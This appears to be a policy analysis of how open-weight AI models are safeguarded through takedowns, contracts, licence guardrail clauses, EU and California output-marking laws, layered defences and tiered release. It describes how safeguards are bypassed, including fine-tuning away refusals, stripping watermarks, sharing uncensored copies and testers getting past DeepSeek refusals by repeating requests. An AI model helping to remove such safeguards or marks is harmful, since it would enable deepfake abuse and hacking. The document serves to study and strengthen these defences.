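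Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the 8,318 models they identified on the archive site, or 12%, were no longer on Civitai but were still available. The share of all banned models that survive could be much higher or lower than 12%. Measuring it would require starting from a list of every model Civitai removed and checking how many are still available somewhere.

One weakness of the archive is that it keeps many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections holding these files had no description or an empty one, so members searching by keyword would rarely find and report them. The researchers propose that hosts share digital fingerprints of banned files so that each host could automatically find exact copies, whatever the uploader calls them.

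Fingerprints would work less well for text models, because people often compress a model before sharing it, which changes the file's fingerprint. Here too, a few accounts publish many of the files. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 61% of those who had removed a model's safeguards published only one such model, but three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. Action against those three accounts would affect far more downloads than action against the original uploaders. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The paper argues that this account's models are still available elsewhere, but it did not measure how many. Hosts would also have to cooperate, since 43% of the applications on GitHub mention Ollama, which has its own model library, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

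Closing a whole site can move the activity elsewhere. In May 2025 one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography shut down after a company it relied on withdrew its service, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums over 48 weeks. They used each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect without these events. Deepfake activity ended at or above the estimate on all three forums, and the increase lasted.

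The two events came too close together to separate their effects, and on one forum the rise began before either of them. The study counted posts only on those three forums, so it cannot show whether the total across the internet rose or fell. The site also shared images, whereas a takedown on Hugging Face removes the means of making them. Still, the study offers little support for expecting one host's ban to reduce misuse by itself. A takedown makes a model harder to find on that host, which may stop a casual user, and it works better when other hosts act too.

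### What deployers can put in a contract

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines takes over work a provider would otherwise do. According to Cooley, this includes access controls, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, security repairs and compliance with privacy law. The firm may also lack an indemnity, which is a provider's promise to cover certain losses if the model's output causes legal trouble. Cooley advises firms to compare running a model themselves with using a provider before they choose, and to check where a modified model came from and which licences apply to it.

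Contracts can settle who does this work. A deployer can identify the suppliers, staff and customers it has agreements with, so it avoids most of the obstacles a developer faces in trying to enforce a licence against strangers. A clause on permitted use can repeat the restrictions in the model's licence and add others that suit the product. If a customer breaches the clause, the deployer can cut off the service without first going to court.

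Such a clause achieves little if nobody can detect a breach. The contract therefore also needs to specify what the system logs, such as the account, the time, the model version and any warning from the guard, and how long the deployer keeps the records. Logging conflicts with one of the main reasons for choosing an open-weight model, which is to keep data private. A hospital that does not want a supplier to read its staff's questions could keep the full logs itself and give the supplier only counts of blocked requests, with a right to see more after a serious incident.

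An audit clause lets the other party check that the safeguards are still in place. For open-weight models, the most useful check is to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning. A clause on incident reports should define an incident, set a deadline and name the person to tell. Otherwise, a supplier that discovers a way around its safeguard may fix the problem without telling other customers, who remain exposed.

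Staff access needs its own terms, because an employee who can copy the weights or switch off the guard can bypass every other safeguard. A firm can limit these powers to a few people, record each use and require a second person to approve changes. Such terms are similar to those for any sensitive software, and their effect depends on whether anyone checks the logs. They restrain honest organisations and make it easier to hold careless ones responsible, but a fraudulent firm will not sign them.

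Many deployers have not taken basic precautions. The exposed machines that SentinelOne and Censys found let anyone on the internet use the open models running on them. If a stranger uses one of these models to write spam, any log will point to the machine's owner. Requiring a password or keeping the machine off the public internet would prevent most of this misuse without changing the model. But many owners are probably hobbyists with no contract requiring either precaution, so the makers of their software may be better placed to protect them by making the safe setting the default.

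## How do licences and laws oblige people to keep the safeguards?

A licence can oblige everyone who accepts it to keep a model's safeguards, whereas a contract between a deployer and its supplier binds only those two. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have also required many companies to mark the content their AI systems generate. Breaches of these duties are often easier to detect than breaches of limits on what a model may be used for, because an outsider can test the safeguard itself, for example by checking whether a published model still refuses harmful requests or whether a website's pictures still carry a mark.

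### Licence clauses that protect safeguards

The chip company NVIDIA also publishes open-weight models, and it has changed its licence terms on safeguards several times. In June 2024, its terms did not mention safeguards (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, they included a clause that automatically ended a user's rights if the user bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. Under the October 2025 terms, users who do this keep their rights if they put in a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025).

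The exception matters to honest firms. A poison-control centre might find that a general filter blocks questions its staff need to ask, and replace it with one built for toxicology. Under the April wording, the centre would have lost its licence for doing so. The October wording allows the change but doesn't say how to test whether the new filter is similar enough, so the centre and NVIDIA could disagree. Naming a safety test and a minimum score in the licence would settle most such disputes.

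The clause does not require intent, so a firm whose harmless fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals could lose its rights without noticing.

NVIDIA's definition of a guardrail covers technical limits, safety guardrails and their settings, encryption, and security and authentication mechanisms. It does not mention watermarks. A watermark identifies a model's output but does not limit what the model can do, so a court might not count it as a guardrail. A developer that wants its licence to protect a watermark should name the watermark in the licence.

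After a breach, the user's rights under the licence end without any notice from NVIDIA. The October licence makes its permissions explicitly conditional on compliance, which would help NVIDIA sue for copyright infringement if copyright protects weights. However, the clause may not bind someone who receives a modified model, because the licence lets users publish modified models under different terms.

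NVIDIA's newer agreement, released in April 2026, has no guardrail clause (NVIDIA, 2026). It also omits the ethics terms that the older licence incorporated, and it makes the permission irrevocable except for users who bring certain patent or copyright lawsuits. This agreement governs *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a Z.ai model that NVIDIA distributes, according to the model's download page, so removing the model's refusals does not in itself breach the agreement. NVIDIA's Community Model License, however, forbids bypassing guardrails, so users have to check which licence covers each model.

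### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that people can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose that deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest were generated or manipulated by AI.

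These duties apply to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. Reed Smith (2026) explains that under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the duties cover open-source systems but not open-source components, including models, that do not form a complete system. A developer that publishes only model weights therefore has no marking duty under Article 50, but a firm that uses those weights to run an image-generation website does.

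A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission, companies that sign the Code can rely on its measures, while those that don't must show that their own measures are adequate. Signing does not prove compliance, and authorities can still investigate a signatory.

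The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires two layers of marking. The first is a note in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated. The provider signs this note digitally so that software can check who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it. The second is an invisible watermark in the content itself. The layers complement each other because metadata can carry precise information but is easy to lose, while a watermark holds less information but is harder to separate from the content.

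Text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this threshold because current methods reach a basic level of reliability at about that length, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Until then, many scam messages, fake reviews and abusive posts will be too short to require a mark.

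Reed Smith lists further outputs that the Commission's guidelines exclude, including translations and source code. Excluding code fits the evidence, since every text watermark in the OpenStamp comparison was less reliable on code. But the exclusion also means Article 50(2) does not require a mark on malicious software that an AI system writes.

Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. They may limit the detector for ordinary text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and police, because its results could mislead the public.

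Signed metadata works less well when a model runs on a user's own machine. The program needs a secret key to sign each picture, and a user who controls the machine could find the key and sign anything with it. The Code therefore excuses signatories from keeping the key confidential where local use makes that impossible. The signature is then weak evidence of where a picture came from, so identifying its source depends more on the watermark.

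### How the rules for open weights changed

The experts' first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, was much stricter about open-weight models. It would have required signatories to encode marks in the weights during training and to forbid, in their terms of use or documentation, the removal of any mark. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, no longer required marks in the weights.

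| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in open weights | Required | No specific measure | No specific measure |
| Marking by model developers in general | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Ban on removing marks | All marks | All marks, with exceptions such as security testing | Metadata only, with exceptions such as security testing and research |
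| Models under open-source licences | Same ban | Telling users about the ban is enough | Telling users about "this best practice" is enough |

The final ban protects metadata, the layer that is easiest to lose, but not the invisible watermark. For open-source models, the ban is only advice. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that, even for other products, signatories cannot guarantee that people downstream will comply. However, signatories must not release or advertise tools meant to get round the marks, including both watermarks and metadata.

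When model-level marks are voluntary, work shifts from developers to the companies that use their models. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) says these companies can no longer assume a model will come with a watermark, though they may be able to require one in a commercial contract. A company that downloads open weights for free usually has no such contract, so it has to add the marks itself or buy them from a specialist. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the company remains responsible if a supplier's marks fail.

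The Code now requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) calls this the most notable change to the technical requirements. One option is to include a public signpost in the content that indicates which company's detector to use. Otherwise, someone checking a suspicious picture might have to try dozens of detectors.

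By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers. The signatories listed by the European Commission (2026) include the open-weight model developers Black Forest Labs (which makes Flux), Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, but not NVIDIA, Stability AI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. These four broke no law by not signing, and signing would not have obliged them to put marks in their weights.

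### California's licence rule

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) regulates the licence directly. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These developers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, but not in text. They must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label.

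The hidden disclosure must, as far as is feasible and reasonable, include the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, or link to a web page with this information. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible.

When such a developer licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system capable of adding the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system.

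A developer normally has little to gain from pursuing someone who breaks its licence, but under the Act, a developer that discovers the removal of a safeguard and does nothing is itself liable for $5,000 per violation per day. A single violation would cost it $150,000 after 30 days. However, the duty to revoke the licence begins only when the developer knows about the removal, so it has a reason not to check.

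The rule is also hard to reconcile with permissive licences. The Act makes no exception for open-weight models, so on a plain reading a covered developer could not release an image system under the MIT licence, which has no terms on disclosures. NVIDIA's April 2026 agreement would raise a second problem, because a company cannot easily revoke a permission it has called irrevocable. It is also unclear how to count the monthly users of a model that people run at home. The rule will be easiest to apply to a developer that also runs a popular website for the same system.

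The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the Act from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, sites that provide source code or weights for download must not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required disclosures. Large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines must look for standard provenance data, which records where content came from, and show users what they find. They must not knowingly remove this data where they can avoid it.

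Depending on how courts read it, the duty on hosts could matter more for open-weight models than anything in the European Code. On a narrow reading, the duty covers only systems from developers with more than a million users, because only those developers have to add disclosures. On a broad reading, it covers every image, video or audio system on a site such as Hugging Face, including thousands from hobbyists.

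It is also uncertain whether a host may offer weights whose mark comes from separate code. Anyone who downloads only the weights gets a model that adds no disclosure. If courts decide that hosts may not offer such weights, developers will have to put marks in the weights to stay on the big hosts, and California's rule for hosts will in effect restore the requirement that the European Code dropped. Even a mark in the weights could not convey everything the Act lists. The Stable Signature puts the same 48 bits in every picture a model generates, so the mark could point to a page that names the developer and version, but it could not record when someone made the picture.

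The duties start at different times:

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New systems must mark their output, and deployers must label deepfakes | Covered developers must add disclosures, offer a detector and include the licence term |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market before August must mark their output | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Duties begin for hosts and large platforms |
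| 2 February 2027 | Signatories' watermark detectors must work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras, phones and recorders must be able to mark what they capture |

### A firm that removes the mark

Suppose a developer runs a picture website with five million monthly users, some of them in California, and publishes the image model behind it. The model's decoder puts a watermark in every picture. The licence copies NVIDIA's October 2025 clause but names watermarks as a guardrail, and it includes the term California requires. A French firm downloads the model, removes the watermark, and in October 2026 opens its own picture service, which soon has 200,000 monthly users in Europe and California.

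Under the licence, the firm's rights end when it removes the mark, unless it adds a substantially similar one. The developer does not have to prove that anyone misused a picture. It can check for the mark by ordering pictures from the service and running its detector on them, though it may need other evidence that the service uses its model.

Because the service is new, Article 50 requires the firm to mark its output from the day it opens. The firm can still comply after removing the developer's watermark if it adds its own watermark and signed metadata and offers a detector. If it leaves the pictures unmarked, authorities can demand information, order corrections and impose fines. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act does not require the developer to intervene.

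California's rule is stricter about replacing the watermark. The French firm has too few users to be a covered developer, but it licenses the model from one, so it must keep the system capable of adding the original developer's disclosure. That disclosure must include the developer's name and be detectable by the developer's tool. A different watermark with the French firm's name would probably not be enough, even if it worked just as well. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change.

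If the firm carries on after that, the state attorney general or a city or county lawyer can ask a court to stop it and make it pay their legal fees. The Act's $5,000 penalty applies to any "violator", and it is unclear whether a licensee counts as one. A court order would be harder to enforce in France, but the firm would risk losing its Californian customers. If its service passed a million monthly users, the firm would probably become a covered developer itself.

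The firm might also upload its unmarked version to Hugging Face. Since the original developer is covered, a court could well find that from January 2027 the host must remove the copy once it knows the disclosure is missing. The European rules would not require removal if the upload were only a model, not a complete system.

### An anonymous private user

Now suppose a man downloads the same model under a false name, removes the watermark and makes fake nude pictures of a colleague on his own computer. He has broken the same licence term as the firm, but the developer does not know he exists. The 96-hour period for revoking his licence starts when the developer discovers the breach, so it never begins. Even if the developer did revoke the licence, the model would stay on his computer.

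The marking laws barely affect him. Article 50(2) targets providers that put systems on the market or into service, and he offers nothing that an authority could inspect. He is not a covered developer in California. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data in any pictures he posts, but they will find none, and missing data does not show that a picture is fake. Laws against the abuse itself may still apply if the police can find him.

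Most private users are less determined than this. They run models as downloaded and would leave a watermark in place if there were one, so whether their pictures carry a mark depends on the developer. The first draft of the Code would have affected these users, but the final version only encourages developers to help.

### Can a law require marks that may not last?

One objection to these laws is that they require reliable watermarks, which engineers cannot yet deliver. Ordinary fine-tuning can erase most of a text watermark, and heavy paraphrasing can hide it. Neither the European Code nor the California Act sets a maximum error rate, so a company could comply by using a mark that fails in practice. The public might then trust unmarked content more than it should.

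For online services, the European duty doesn't depend on a watermark in the model's weights surviving fine-tuning, because it applies to the finished system. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards, against deliberate removal and against changes such as cropping, paraphrasing and translation. If fine-tuning has erased the mark that came with a model, the firm has to add another, and it can do so on its own server, where customers cannot switch it off. The survey of 50 image generators found that most did not mark their pictures reliably, even though working methods existed. A legal duty can change that without any technical advance.

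The words "technically feasible" also let the standard rise as methods improve. In the meantime, signatories could evade it, because they may use their own tests until common ones exist. How much they evade it will depend on the authorities, who have had little time to build a record of enforcement. By 5 December 2026, California's Act had been in force for four months, and the marking duty had covered older European systems for three days.

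The objection is much stronger for models that people download, since nobody can make users keep a mark or replace one that has faded. For text, this supports the decision to drop the requirement for marks in open weights. Developers would have had to accept some loss of quality for a signal that often disappears when users adapt the model. The decision is harder to defend for images, because the Stable Signature is easy to add and survives most ordinary editing. A requirement limited to images would not have stopped the man with the fake nudes, but it would have marked the pictures made by many people who never change the model they download.

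## Do the measures add up when combined?

None of these measures is reliable alone. AISI accepts that none offers a hard guarantee, but expects them to reduce risk, "especially in combination". *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach, called defence in depth, to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but whatever passes through one slice will probably hit the next. The slices are training, safeguards in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's own ability to withstand harm. The stack works only if the holes are in different places, and with open-weight models they often line up.

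### Three measures that each stop half

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each try once to misuse a model protected by three measures, each of which would stop half of them on its own. If the measures fail independently, 500 people get past the first, 250 past the first two and 125 (12.5%) past all three. If the same 500 people can defeat every measure, the second and third stop no one else, and 50% get through.

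Real groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are skilled enough to defeat any of the measures, while each of the other 800 has a 37.5% chance of getting past any one of them. Each measure alone still stops half of the 1,000. Together they let through the 200 skilled people and about 42 others, or 24%. A developer who tested the measures separately would get 50% in all three versions of the example, and would have to test the whole combination to see the difference.

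The benefit also depends on who does the harm. If all 1,000 people would do equal harm, stopping all but 242 prevents 76% of the harm. If each skilled person would do 100 times as much harm as any other person, the same three measures prevent less than 4%. Combined measures are therefore more promising against harassment, which many people can commit on a small scale, than against hacking, where a few capable people could do most of the damage.

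The calculation so far assumes that each person tries only once. Even with independent failures, a person with a 12.5% chance per attempt has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In practice, when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A host can suspend an account after several suspicious requests, but nobody monitors attempts on a private machine.

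With open-weight models, a single action can also defeat several measures. Someone who runs a model on their own computer escapes the host's filter, logs and threat of suspension, and retraining the model may weaken both its refusals and its watermark. A developer who lists these five safeguards may in effect have only two, because the first three fail together when people run the model privately and the other two can fail together when they retrain it.

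Combining measures helps more when they fail for different reasons. For example, skill at retraining a language model does not help anyone get a dangerous order past the checks of a company that makes DNA to order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such checks among the ways society can protect itself against biological attacks, but cautions that there is little concrete evidence on how well most protections of this kind work against AI-related harm.

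Watermarks do not fit the multiplication at all, because they don't stop anyone from making content.

### When one person shares a modified copy

Now suppose one of the 200 skilled people publishes a copy of the model that does not refuse requests and that anyone can run privately. The 758 people whom the measures had stopped then only need to find that copy and run it.

| Share of the 758 who find and run the copy | Total who get through |
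|---|---|
| None | 242 |
| 10% | 318 |
| 50% | 621 |
| 90% | 924 |

If half of them find it, more people get past three measures than would have got past one measure without sharing.

Only one person has to publish a tampered copy for others to get it. If each of the 200 people able to tamper with the model independently has a 1% chance of publishing a copy, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. Better tamper resistance that cut their number to 100 would lower this only to 63%, while cutting it to 20 would lower it to 18%. Making tampering harder therefore does little to prevent sharing until it excludes nearly everyone who might share.

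For popular models, someone has already published a copy without safeguards, and the remaining question is how many people will use it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI released it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, treats sharing as the central problem. It divides users by their resources, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer, and concludes that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. It also notes that running or retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That would keep many people from using a shared copy at home, but they could still pay a company to run it for them. Fewer people can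 run a stripped model themselves as models grow, but the Framework cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between safeguarded and stripped models also widens.

### What changes each user's behaviour?

The four users from the opening section respond to different measures:

| User | Most likely to change their behaviour | Unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding firm | Licence and contract terms, a requirement to repeat safety tests | Takedowns of modified models it would not use |
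| Careless developer | Refusals, filters and secure settings that are on by default | Licence terms, optional safeguards |
| Low-skilled misuser | Refusals, filters on hosted models, takedowns | Licence terms, a watermark shared by all users |
| Skilled, determined misuser | Missing knowledge that is hard to restore, no access to the weights | Licence terms, refusals, removable filters |

The measures come closest to adding up when the user is a law-abiding firm. Nobody there is trying to defeat the safeguards, so one mistake need not cause another. For example, an engineer who weakens the model's refusals during fine-tuning does not also switch off the guard model by doing so. The measures can also support each other, as when a contract requires a safety test that reveals the weakened refusals.

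Adding measures helps a careless developer only if the measures need no attention. A guard model that is on by default may prevent harm, but one that the developer has to find and install probably won't. Three optional safeguards may protect this developer no better than one, because someone who skips the first will probably skip the others.

Combined measures could hinder low-skilled misusers the most, but only while modified copies are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from a hosting platform as "a significant barrier" to many casual malicious users, although motivated people can find copies elsewhere. Takedowns therefore protect the value of refusals, because removing a copy without refusals makes a low-skilled person more likely to end up with the original model, which may still refuse harmful requests.

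The most important measures against skilled misusers come before release: filtering the training data, where that works, or keeping the weights private. Defences outside the model, such as fixing software flaws, remain useful because they do not depend on which model the attacker has.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February, recommends layered safeguards for AI in general but is more cautious about open-weight models. It finds "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard and monitor them, and adds that researchers still struggle to test how robust the safeguards are. Three months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had called technical protections for open-weight models "immature".

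The Report accepts that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For other models, it does not conclude that developers should stop publishing weights, but it calls for tests before release that account for malicious fine-tuning. Its evidence ends in December 2025, before GLM-5.3 and the TamperBench results, and neither gives much reason to be more optimistic.

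### Open release with layered safeguards

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) rejects framing the debate as a choice between dangerous openness and safe restriction. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker. Restriction would also hurt countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.

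Gomes maps five threats, including the removal of safeguards, against four layers of protection: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. No layer covers every threat. Liability, for example, gives a company a reason to keep its safeguards but does little about someone who misuses a model privately and not for profit.

The proposal relies most on hardware. New AI chips would each contain a tamper-resistant component that could verify and report how people use the chip. As a start, the chips would log training runs above a certain size and check in regularly with an oversight body. The most capable models would run only as approved, verified copies. Gomes answers the objection that some people would still evade these rules by comparing them to door locks, which do not prevent all burglaries either.

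The evidence that restriction displaces risk is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't compare misuse with and without open weights.

Gomes criticises rules in European law that are based on the size of a training run, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. The hardware layer has the same gap, since a chip that logs only large training runs would miss these changes too. Older chips would also lack these controls for years, and people already make abusive images on ordinary computers. It is also hard to see how a model could obey the rule on approved copies and still be free for anyone to copy and run. For the most capable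 models, Gomes's position may be closer to restricted release than the paper's title suggests.

### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. Most models could remain fully open, and those already published might not have to be withdrawn. More dangerous models with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares its health data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. A model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all", even if this leaves most of the world without access to it.

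A sandbox avoids much of the problem of shared copies because it gives users no file to share. Verified access is weaker, since one approved researcher could leak the weights. Both cost money to run, and neither suits a firm that wants to adapt a model freely on its own machines.

The harder problem is deciding which tier a model belongs in. *Beyond the Binary* calls for shared standards because one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes closer to a working scheme by defining three zones. In the green zone, developers may publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, they restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone they suspend release. But the choice of zone depends on a developer's overall judgement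 of the model's abilities, its likely users and how much harm society can absorb, so two developers could place the same model in different zones.

The Framework presents Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, although that model's safeguards proved easy to get round. The Framework's standard requires more than refusals, because the model must still be acceptable after someone has removed them. A tiered system prevents harm only if developers are willing to stop when a model fails that standard.

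### Judging a model by what it adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much an open model adds to the risk from tools people already have, which they call its marginal risk. Their six-part assessment identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. It then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and sets out the remaining uncertainties. They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete.

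Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in their two worked examples. For intimate images made without consent, they found considerable added risk. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but a shared model trained on one person makes them much easier for non-experts. Since many image generators run on a laptop or even a phone, they consider it generally infeasible to stop the general-purpose models from spreading, but they think hosts can and should act against versions tailored to abuse.

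Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk when used to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used open models to automate the work maliciously. Their conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Open models have since become far better at hacking, so the assessment needs repeating. The method allows for this because people using it must state which assumptions might fail.

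Critics object mainly to what each new model is compared with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open model against the previous one a "slippery slope". If every release raised the total risk by 5%, the total would more than double after 15 releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify in their safety policies whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

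Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models can also weaken safeguards. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies let them reduce their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI still considers measuring added risk sensible in general.

Both comparisons are useful, because a fixed starting point shows how much risk has accumulated and a comparison with current models shows what withholding the next one would achieve. A developer that used only the fixed starting point might withhold a model without preventing much misuse. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their method settles release decisions, since it does not weigh the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen risks.

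### Where the positions part

These positions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in extreme cases, and *Beyond the Binary* would leave most models open. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on three factual questions.

The value of combining these measures depends partly on how many misusers give up when misuse becomes slightly harder. If most do, refusals, filters and takedowns are worth having even though experts can avoid them, and the case for open release with safeguards is stronger. Many of the people who used Hugging Face's public pages to try to digitally undress someone were probably looking for an easy tool. But researchers have not followed such people after a refusal or takedown to see how many stop. A host could gather some evidence by counting how many of the users who search for a removed model then download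 a substitute.

The measures' combined effect also depends on how quickly modified copies reach people who could not have made them. Small models spread easily, so a tiered system can only act on them before release. Large models need specialised chips, so the companies that own the chips have a chance to check their customers. Price alone will not keep people away. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for older closed models of similar ability. If companies run modified versions as cheaply and don't check their customers, a model's size will offer little protection.

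The positions also depend on whether withholding weights works when other developers publish theirs. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model AISI had tested. By late July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overtaken it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks. If Z.ai alone had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers might have waited only weeks for a more capable model. Özcan and colleagues similarly note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models comparable to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable safety tests. They conclude that developers need common standards, whereas Gomes concludes that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain the spread.

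A joint decision to withhold would achieve more. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models by a wide margin, so the companies that keep those models' weights private are delaying access to the most dangerous abilities. AISI estimated the delay in hacking ability at four to seven months, but warned that this does not predict how soon open models will match the large advances closed models made in April 2026.

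Even a delay of a few months can help if defenders use it. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model that is equally capable. A delay does much less for someone whose photographs are already online, because they cannot make their face harder to copy before the next image model arrives.
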